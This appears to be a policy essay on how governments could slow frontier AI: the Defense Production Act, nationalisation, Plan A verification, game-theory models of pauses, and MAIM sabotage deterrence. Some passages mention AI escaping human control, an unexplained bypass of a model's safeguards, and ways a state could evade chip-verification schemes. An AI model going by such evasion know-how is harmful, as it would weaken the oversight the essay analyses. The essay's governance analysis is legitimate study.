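The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and put them ahead of other work. He can also allocate scarce materials and facilities for national defence, so in theory he could direct AI chips away from a training run he wanted to stop. A company could object in court that Congress wrote the act to increase production.

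The government can also use the act to find out what laboratories have. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, although President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes a quarterly survey under section 705 that would include models the laboratories use only internally. This could expose a company that keeps a finished model secret and uses it to build the next one. But a laboratory that started cheating just after one survey would have three months until the next, enough time at a research multiplier of 2 to make six months of progress at the ordinary pace.

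Section 708 could give the laboratories something close to an antitrust waiver without a new law. It lets the president set up voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that take part a legal defence against antitrust suits. Frazier and Rozenshtein want the laboratories to use it to agree on when they would not deploy models with certain capabilities, which would be a smaller step than agreeing to limit training.

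The attorney general must first find, in consultation with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has already criticized the laboratories' request for a waiver. Because these agreements are voluntary, a company that wanted to race could stay out.

The Defense Production Act doesn't let a president take over a company. The original act let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he lacked the authority. A president who wanted to seize a laboratory would probably need a new statute.

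He would also need a lot of money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value, when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the government could also have to pay for model weights and unpublished methods. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, UA.News reports, and such an offering sells only part of a company.

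A government that only wants a slowdown could avoid most of this cost. When courts decide whether a restriction on the use of property is a taking, they usually weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the rule. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. The case concerned land, but it suggests that Congress could suspend frontier training for a limited time far more cheaply than it could buy the laboratories. A permanent ban that destroyed most of a company's value would be more likely to require compensation.

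### Threats and powers used in 2026

The year's first large dispute between the government and an AI laboratory was about military use. Anthropic had built Claude into classified government systems, but it ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, wanted to decide which lawful uses were acceptable. In February it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply.

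It did not carry out that threat, but Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that discourages defence contractors from using its products. A federal judge in California suspended these measures in March, while an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand in April as the litigation continued. The government showed that it could punish a laboratory without owning it. But it used this power to demand fewer restrictions on AI, so the episode is poor evidence that state control would bring more caution.

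The government later temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, because officials believed that someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review argues that White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and laboratories appear to have improvised the decision, and that nobody has settled who has the authority to make it. The block applied to a finished model, so it would have done little to slow Anthropic's research.

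For new models in general, the government relied on an executive order of 2 June that asked, but did not require, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. Trump had backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The Cairo Review mentions reports that executives now believe they are expected to give the government early access, so the review may be less voluntary in practice.

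Public ownership was still only a proposal. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Senator Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go to a public fund with voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before that. The Cairo Review also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

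The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, estimates that the administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies. Small stakes would not give the government control, because a shareholder with a few percent of a company can't order it to pause. Sanders's fund would be large enough to influence several competitors at once, but it would also pay dividends to the public, which would give voters a financial reason to want the companies to keep growing.

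Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes a form of soft control aimed more directly at automated research. Each developer would promise the president to spend at least 75 percent of its computing power on serving users, and the evaluators already inside the laboratories would verify this. The column cites an estimate that developers now spend less than 40 percent on running models for use.

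If a company raised the share of its computing power used outside research from 40 to 75 percent, the share left for research would fall from 60 to 25 percent. But if its total computing power grew 2.5 times a year, research would have as much as before within about a year. A fixed limit on the amount of computing power for research would constrain it for longer than a limit on its share. Evaluators would also have to decide how to count the computing power used by customers who do AI research with the company's models.

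### A president who wants to win

Trump's objection to a slowdown is mainly about China. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that after Amodei's first essay in September, Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) adds that because Congress is divided, it is unlikely to force him to act before a serious incident.

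Within weeks Trump had approved the voluntary White House accord and created a new body to oversee AI policy. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, Clayton has 120 days to report on the risks, the opportunities and the proper role of the federal government, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. The group will also recommend ways to respond better to hacks and other incidents under existing powers, but its charter gives it no authority to stop a training run.

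Clayton shares the president's view of the race. "The risk of not being first is high," he said when he took the job. He told CNBC that no American should think halting AI development was a good strategy, according to *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét* in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. The Justice Department formed its own task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

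By November Trump was speaking more cautiously about AI. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that it was almost completely good but had some bad elements, which governments had to manage very carefully. In the same speech he promised to oppose anything that would "control and stifle" it. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he rejected "globalist" regulation, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". The difference matters because someone who objects only to globalist regulation could still accept strict American rules.

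His administration had meanwhile moved to restrict China's access to computing power. Business Standard reports that the Commerce Department told data-centre operators in five countries to get an American licence before giving customers there advanced American chips. The rule, which is meant to slow a competitor, shows that the administration will restrict AI when it expects this to help the United States win.

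By 3 December Trump had become more willing to have companies check their models, but he still wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies that had signed the accord agreed that day on deadlines for carrying it out. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. On the same day Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure. The White House expects the law to allow more data centres, according to WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

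The main weakness of a merger as a way to enforce a slowdown is that it depends on the government choosing restraint. If each of five American laboratories is 90 percent likely to comply, the figure used earlier, the chance that all five comply is 59 percent. Merging them raises the chance of restraint only if the government is more than 59 percent likely to choose it, and nothing Trump had said or done by early December 2026 suggests a figure that high. His term runs until January 2029, more than a year after nearly all of Anthropic's research would be automated according to Todd's extrapolation.

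Trump may come under pressure to change his mind. The Townhall column cites a September poll in which most respondents, including most of his own voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. If a serious incident persuaded him to slow American development, a merged project would let him do so with one order. The next president could reverse that order just as easily unless Congress had written the limit into law.

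### A race that defeats itself

Clayton argues that being first would help the United States deal with dangers from its adversaries. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, starts from similar assumptions and reaches the opposite conclusion. A state would start a national race project because it believed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understood this. The paper argues that if both beliefs are true, the race itself is extremely dangerous.

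A rival that expects to lose permanently has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. Each side also has less time to make its system controllable, because it might lose the race if it is cautious. Even a state that wins and keeps control of its AI would have given a small group enough power to overwhelm the democratic institutions it entered the race to protect.

An example shows how these dangers combine. Suppose an American project would have a 70 percent chance of finishing first if nothing went wrong. If it had an 85 percent chance of avoiding war along the way and an 80 percent chance of keeping control of what it built, its chance of success would be

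0.7 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 48 percent.

That figure doesn't yet include the danger to democracy at home.

Supporters of a race can reply that holding back may be worse. If China would go ahead regardless, the United States would give up even that 48 percent by holding back, and the world would still face any risks from the Chinese project. But if China would hold back too, racing trades a safer situation for a roughly even chance of disaster or defeat. Katzke and Futerman treat the choice as a trust dilemma, so cooperation depends on whether each side can verify in time that the other is keeping the deal.

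A national project could make that harder. The Cairo Review points out that Beijing already steers its laboratories through registration requirements, data rules, state contracts and the allocation of computing power. It has less need to own them, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make them competitive. But if the American laboratories visibly became part of the national-security state, Chinese leaders would have more reason to treat their progress as a military threat and bring their own companies under closer control. One possible benefit is that two governments that each fully control their laboratories could at least make promises on their behalf.

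### Who would control the project

The concern about democracy applies even if no other country is racing. Governments have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders, and some of those people can refuse. A government with the only human-level AI could replace many of them. If a slowdown held AI at that level for years, a single project would have, for all that time, a vast expert workforce that no court, opposition party or newspaper could match.

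In its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic, a private company, refused to let the government use its model for mass surveillance, and the public heard about it. A merged project might lose this kind of public refusal, because the people who objected would be employees of the government or dependent on its contracts, and secrecy laws could prevent them from speaking. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to the proposals for public stakes on related grounds. Lichtenberg quotes his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in an American social credit system.

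Defenders of a single national project can answer that private development may also concentrate power. If one company wins the race, its chief executive could end up with similar power without being elected. That is a good reason not to leave everything to the companies, but a weaker reason to merge them now, because while there are several laboratories, each can expose what another is doing, and an elected government can regulate all of them.

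Harris and Harris support a national project but accept that ordinary checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They recommend safeguards similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. The American nuclear system is a poor model because its safeguards mainly prevent a launch without the president's order, and the president can order a strike without anyone else's consent. An AI project would need stricter rules, such as requiring approval from Congress or a court for certain uses and letting inspectors whom the president can't dismiss read the project's logs.

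Soft control avoids part of the problem because a licensing agency can stop a training run without possessing the model, and companies can still challenge its orders in court. But a president who wanted to race could tell the agency to approve every application, unless Congress had set the limits by statute and the courts were willing to enforce them.

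## A verified pause or a joint project between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can use its own laws to stop a laboratory in the other country. If both governments promised to slow AI development, each would need a way to verify that the other was complying, and enough time to respond if it wasn't.

### The deal in Plan A

Plan A depends on such a deal. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the plan's timeline. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. Over the next five years the consortium lets AI improve in stages, up to the level of top human experts. From 2035 it holds AI at that level while researchers work on alignment, and from 2040 it relaxes the limits if the systems are safe enough.

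Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train models between the two pauses, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a contributor to the scenario. They would use data centres that both governments can inspect, under a capability ceiling that rises for both countries at the same time. The post argues that China might agree because its leaders share some of American leaders' worries about AI, and because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

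The governments would first take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and inspectors would check that these companies supplied only licensed customers. The governments would then trace existing chips, mostly by checking sales records and looking for very large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of them. Finally, the governments would move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could visit.

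The AI Futures Project would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Open research would make it harder to hide a breakthrough made at a declared site. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, the members would also use it to work out what to regulate, because they could all see what the companies were about to try.

Governments that see the same research may still disagree about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how to make chips visible but includes no decision procedures. If China wanted to raise the ceiling and the United States thought the next models were unsafe, the dispute could end the deal even though nobody had cheated.

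### What hidden chips could do

If China hid the 1.5 percent of its chips that the search missed, its secret project in the scenario would have computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 in the scenario, and about half of them do AI research. The secret project would therefore have 1/200 of the computing power used for AI research in the rest of the world. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, the project would need 14 years to make one year of ordinary progress. The AI Futures Project calculates that the project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

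Better algorithms could shorten this, and if research were open, the secret project could use every published discovery. Plan A would therefore get most of its progress from more computing power, which the secret project doesn't have. Regulators would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, and away from new model designs that anyone could use after reading a paper.

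The 98.5 percent figure may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate is 660,000, which is about a third of China's total computing power and more than the secret project has in the scenario. With 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the project would need about 8 years to make a year of ordinary progress.

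Plan A's inspectors would have some advantage over American customs officers because China would help them count the chips. But a Chinese government that meant to cheat would have good reason to leave out the chips that the United States had already failed to trace. Smuggled chips would become less important as they aged. Even 1.6 million H100-equivalents would be only 0.8 percent of the world's stock in the scenario's 2029.

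The search also depends on countries outside the original bargain. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. He thinks Plan A assumes these conflicts away. If even one important chipmaking country stayed outside the deal, it could supply a defector with new chips, which would be worse than a few old chips missing from the count.

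A deal that fails late may also leave the world worse off than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous than one without Plan A, because there would be far more chips by then. This matters less to people who think a race without a deal is almost certain to end in disaster. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and expects a shortage of chips to keep progress gradual, could reasonably prefer no deal. Plan A's answer is that each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down.

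### A longer halt

The main alternative is to stop sooner and wait longer. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* gives the highlights of fifteen articles. The draft would halt all work that advances general AI but let people keep using today's applications. The halt could last decades, according to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

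Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks chips and limits the computation used for training. The draft prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of top speed, a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need about five years to reach the training limit. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need less than an hour and a half at the same rate, so enforcing the limit depends on an accurate count of chips.

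Better algorithms would weaken the limit over time. If the computation needed for a given level of performance continued to fall threefold a year, after five years a training run at the limit would produce a model that takes 243 times as much computation to train today. The draft therefore restricts dangerous research as well as training. Restrictions on research are harder to enforce, because a small group of researchers can develop an idea without a large data centre.

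A defector would start from weaker AI under this treaty than under Plan A, so it would have less help with its research. But it might gain more if it succeeded, because it could end up with the most capable AI in the world, whereas under Plan A it would have to compete with countries that already use expert-level AI for research and defence. The treaty therefore gives inspectors more time at first, but they have to keep finding hidden projects for decades.

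### A joint laboratory

The two countries could also replace their rival programmes with a joint project. Supporters often mention CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, and Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. CERN gives each member state one vote and publishes its results. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with a 61 percent share and managed the system. An AI project like Intelsat would let the United States share the benefits while keeping control, while one like CERN would give China an equal say.

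Neither CERN nor Intelsat is a close precedent for a project between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union were not among CERN's member states. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might likewise refuse to join an AI project in which the United States held most of the votes.

The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, would have given an international authority control of dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The leader in AI would similarly have to decide whether to hand over its best models before or after its rival's chips were under joint control.

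A joint laboratory would make one kind of cheating easier to recognise. Any large training run outside it would be a breach, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a national company was working within its limits. They would still have to find hidden chips.

The joint laboratory could also help a defector. Scientists from both countries would learn its methods, and one of them might copy the model weights. A secret project with those weights would start at the frontier instead of six months behind, so only a lack of chips would slow it down.

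The host country could go further and seize the laboratory. Splitting the chips equally between the two countries would reduce this risk less than one might expect. If the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, a country that kept its half of the chips could still work at 71 percent of the joint pace. A joint project removes the reason for open competition between national laboratories, but it may increase the reward for breaking away.

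### An agreement with a clock

All these arrangements depend on catching a secret advance in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how the time available to respond changes during a pause, taking his main scenario from the AI Futures Project.

In the model, a takeoff period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and with the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast with the AI at the end of the period as with the AI at the beginning. As a result, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

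The follower is six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader accounts for 81 percent of its progress at first, but closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap shrinks. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Both countries could gain a lot from pausing together. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe in the scenario is 80 percent. It falls to 27 percent with a joint pause of 12 months, 7 percent with 24 months, and 2.3 percent with 36 months, provided both continue their safety research. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country's takeoff also finishes, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

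Restraint at home can increase the overall risk if the rival keeps racing. Gan tests a rule that requires researchers to use a model from some months earlier, which resembles Amodei's proposed waiting period. The rule lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent. It slows the leader near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

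To see whether a joint pause would hold, Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for having full strategic control. Each expects half of that control unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the notation used earlier,

C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

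T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

If inspectors catch a defector in time, the other country restarts and both race, so the defector's payoff after a timely response (P) is also 1.0. The deterrence threshold is then

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to find a secret advance. They have a 32 percent chance of finding it in that time if they would take 31 months on average, a rate of 0.032 findings a month. Later in the pause they have less time, so they would need to find advances faster to keep the same chance.

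The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, while both countries continue to build data centres. After two years, computing power has grown 16-fold. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so a defector's own research is four times as fast as at the start. The progress it makes by learning from the leader doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by only about half, to 5.74 months.

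| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the deal after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

If inspections did not improve, the chance of finding a secret advance in time would fall to 17 percent after two years. Defecting would then be worth 2.8 on average, compared with 2.5 for complying, before subtracting the cost of inspections. The incentive to defect would therefore grow during the pause, even if everyone complied and the visible lead did not change.

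The two countries can respond by paying for more inspections, up to a point. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, and monitoring costs each of them 27 times the monthly rate of findings. The most they would pay for is therefore 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. That rate is enough to keep both sides honest only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, the catch-up time is shorter than that, and the inspections needed would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating.

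If monitoring cost half as much, 3.45 months would be enough and the deal could hold until month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause in Gan's example would end before a secret project could catch up, so his calculation no longer applies. Several other changes also affect how long the deal could hold.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
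| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but remains six months behind | Never |
| Both do the same safety research under inspection | 25.5 |

The last change helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that if the follower did as much safety research as the leader, the risk during a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. With his payoffs, that reduction raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, which extends the deal by more than six months.

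Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, far beyond any of these dates. If computing power doubled every six months over that period, it would grow about 1,000-fold. A cap on new chips would slow the fall in the model's catch-up time, which would stay at 12 months if computing power didn't grow at all. But Plan A relies on that growth to pay for its benefits. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, every American receives a dividend tied to computing power, and voters might not support the pause without it.

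Letting other companies catch up would give China a larger stake in the deal, but it could also make defection harder to deter. In Gan's example, cooperation could last until month 25.7 if the leader expected only 45 percent of control in a race. But if the two countries became equally capable, a secret advance would put the defector ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring would deter it unless a breakout needed a longer lead to be decisive. If the defector needed a 12-month lead, the deal could last until month 12.4, but if six months were enough, the deal could never start.

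### How far to trust the dates

Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and no evidence establishes how much governments value survival or control. When he replaces his chosen risks with the scenario's own, 80 percent for a race and 2.3 percent for the pause, a race becomes so dangerous that a leader that discovered a breakout would prefer to keep waiting. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible until after 6.1 months of safety research, and the deal then holds only until month 10.4.

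Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in the model, however good the inspections are. Gan therefore shows when a deal could hold, but he doesn't claim that countries would reach one.

Even with inspections at the threshold for deterrence, a country that defected anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a rate of 0.19 findings a month. Each country would lose 5.2 from inspections at that rate, more than three times what it gains from the deal. A leader who misjudged the odds, or valued control more than Gan assumes, could therefore easily defect and succeed.

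Gan's definition of success may exaggerate the reward for defecting. A breakout succeeds in his game when the follower passes the leader's frozen level. But in his main calibration, the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff first, at month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. The follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's at the same level, and it has nobody left to learn from once it is ahead. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it, perhaps for a cyberattack. A government that cared only about finishing first would have little reason to cheat in this example.

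The clock also applies better to cheating in declared data centres than to cheating with hidden chips. Gan's secret programme keeps gaining computing power as the country's data centres grow. If inspectors controlled the chip factories, a project confined to hidden chips wouldn't gain power this way and would benefit mainly from better algorithms. A government could exploit the growth of declared data centres by disguising a training run or taking over a site.

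Plan A also pauses at a higher level of capability than Gan's example, which stops at the start of the takeoff. In his model, AI at that higher level does research up to ten times as fast with the same chips, so a follower with the same gap to close would probably catch up sooner.

### Checks inside the data centre

The cost of monitoring is among the inputs that most affect Gan's date, and it depends on what engineers can build. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) argues that workable methods exist for checking international agreements on AI. He expects AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, to be harder to check because governments won't want foreigners to inspect them. Large data centres are easier, but inspectors still have to confirm that the declared chips are doing what their owner says and that there are no undeclared chips.

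Verification designs differ in how much the first defector could gain before anyone noticed. One option is for each chip to hold a secret key and use it to sign reports of its location or computations. This would be cheap and wouldn't require regular visits. But a defector who extracted the keys could send false reports, and a flaw that worked on one chip might work on every chip of the same type. The first country to find such a flaw could therefore use much of its declared stock of chips for secret training while the reports still looked normal.

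*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to verify AI computation without chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between machines. The operator commits to these records in advance, so it can't change them after learning which ones the inspectors will check. Inspectors pick records at random and repeat the calculations on computers with no outside connection. If the results don't match, the operator has to explain the difference. The devices that inspectors have to trust are small and simple, which leaves fewer places for an attack.

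Random checks catch large breaches much more reliably than small ones. Suppose inspectors repeat 300 randomly chosen calculations and recognise every false record among them. Their chance of finding at least one is 95 percent if 1 percent of all records are false, but 26 percent if 0.1 percent are. A defector could escape detection for a while by using only 0.1 percent of its chips, but under the square-root rule it would then work at about 3 percent of its full pace.

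This design therefore gives the first secret defector the smallest gain, as long as chip counts also keep the hidden stock small. It still has practical problems. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, and software that forces them to may slow the work down. Repeating calculations can also expose trade secrets and users' data. Plan A's open research would reduce the concern about trade secrets, but users' data would still need protection.

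Accurate records also don't settle whether permitted research is for safety or for capabilities. To judge that, inspectors would have to read a sample of the work itself.

None of this prevents a government from expelling the inspectors and keeping the chips. The other side would know at once, but the defector could start using its entire stock. As a safeguard, chips could be designed to stop working unless both governments regularly renewed a digital licence. If each licence lasted 30 days, the defector would have at most a month of full-speed research. At a research multiplier of 10, that is ten months of ordinary progress, enough to overtake a leader that is six months ahead. A three-day licence would reduce the gain to one month of ordinary progress, but a fault in the renewal system could then shut down ordinary services within days. Licensed chips would also share the weakness of self-reporting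 chips, since a defector who broke the lock could keep using them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. If so, the hardware probably would not make Gan's deal too expensive. Governments would still have to pay inspectors and look for hidden chips, and they might worry more about what inspections reveal to a rival than about the expense. Gan leaves that security risk out of his game.

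The hardware also has to be ready in time. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that a consortium of government and industry coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's permission. If a takeoff lasts only 18 months, governments that start this work after it begins could finish too late.

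### Talks without limits

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that Plan A or something like it will be adopted at 5 to 20 percent. Even if governments follow the plan, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

Fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

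If one country's AI system escaped control or attacked the other country, officials could use an incident channel to explain quickly that they hadn't ordered it. If the two countries had an agreement, they could also use the channel to raise accusations of cheating. But it gives neither government a right to inspect the other's data centres.

Chinese leaders may also want something different from AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to make use of AI rather than achieve AGI. They might therefore give up less by accepting a limit on the most advanced systems. But they might also doubt the danger and suspect that Americans wanted a slowdown to protect their own lead. Alibaba's plans for superintelligence suggest that Chinese companies may not share their government's priorities.

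Beijing wants a role in writing international rules. Semafor's *View* noted in July that China's top diplomat had spoken of accelerating work on a global AI cooperation organisation. Such a body could one day run inspections, but countries can cooperate on AI without agreeing to any restraint.

By the end of November 2026, the dialogue and the incident channel had produced neither limits on AI development nor a way to verify them, and Beijing had rejected a slowdown.

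## Deterrence by threatened sabotage: the MAIM proposal

A government can try to hold a rival back without any agreement by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival powers to deter each other this way, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was at the time running Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI.

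### Why a state would sabotage its rival

The argument for MAIM is that a state is in danger if a rival is about to build superintelligence. The rival may get weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent, or it may lose control of its AI, which could be catastrophic for everyone, including countries that had no part in the project. Promises of good intentions don't help much against either danger. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Even America's allies would have reason to fear an accident.

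The MAIM proposal's greatest concern is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research on AI with no people involved. This corresponds to AL5 on the scale Anthropic uses. During a recursion, a small lead could become a large one.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could act on their fear. Frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that they are hard to put underground. The supply chains for the best hardware are fragile, and security at most laboratories is lax. A company that tried to protect itself against a hostile government would have to divert money and time from its research.

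The possible responses under MAIM form an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage to learn how far its rival has got. It can then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. The early steps give the rival a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether a mild response is enough.

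The proposal includes several measures to keep the threats from starting an accidental war. Governments would tell each other which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Inspections, perhaps aided by AI, would let each side distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary commercial services. Governments would also avoid protecting their projects so well that a rival could no longer disrupt them.

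That last measure conflicts with the security that other slowdown proposals require. Harris and Harris, for example, want hardened facilities, but barriers that keep out thieves will often keep out saboteurs too. A slowdown that relied on MAIM would need laboratories to guard their model weights closely while leaving their data centres exposed to sabotage.

### Will states do this, and should they prepare for it?

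MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers expect MAIM to become "the default regime" and also call on the United States to prepare for it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticizes the original paper for blurring the two and examines only the prediction.

For the prediction to come true, governments have to believe that superintelligence would be decisive, notice that a rival is close to it, and prefer the risk of war to the risk of domination. Wildeford and Delaney doubt all three. China has been only about six months behind the United States, so there may never be a gap large enough for one country to dominate the other. China could also steal the winning model. Most people regard training AI as a normal business activity but would see a missile strike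 on a data centre as an outrage. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

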